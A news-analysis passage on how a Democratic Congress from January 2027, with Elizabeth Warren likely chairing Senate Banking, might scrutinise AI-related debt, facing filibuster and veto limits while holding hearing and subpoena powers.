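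Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027. Warren is very likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee, although the appointment was not yet formal in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Dead on Arrival'* (2026). One of her aides listed AI and "a looming potential financial crisis" among her priorities, according to The Block's *Elizabeth Warren vows scrutiny of prediction markets, Trump family crypto ventures* (2026). The aide also told technology and Wall Street executives to keep their documents and expect tough questions. Maxine Waters is in line to lead the Banking Committee's House counterpart, the Financial Services Committee.

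Passing laws will be much harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Warren wants to abolish the filibuster. She would also need the support of moderate Democrats, some of whom resist proposals that the financial industry strongly opposes, according to Goodman and Carney in *‘Smack-dab in the center’*. Trump could then veto whatever passed. Congress can overturn recent regulations, including the new bank rules, by a simple majority, but the president can veto that too.

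Warren has worked with Republicans before, and earlier in 2026 she helped negotiate a housing law with Tim Scott. Goodman and Carney quote the Republican senator Bernie Moreno as willing to support "serious ideas" that help working people. Disclosure of AI debt is more likely to pass than a new Glass-Steagall or a break-up of the hyperscalers, because legislators can support it without agreeing that a crash is coming. The AI Bubble Transparency Act will lapse when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

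As chair, Warren could do a lot without a new law. She could call Bessent to testify about AI debt, whereas in June she could only ask Scott to call him. The committee could also subpoena private lenders if its rules and members allowed. Chris Van Hollen, who also signed the January letter, told Goodman and Carney that he wants the committee to look into the stock market's dependence on a few big AI companies. Hearings could reveal, possibly within months, loan terms that neither the Fed nor FSOC has published.
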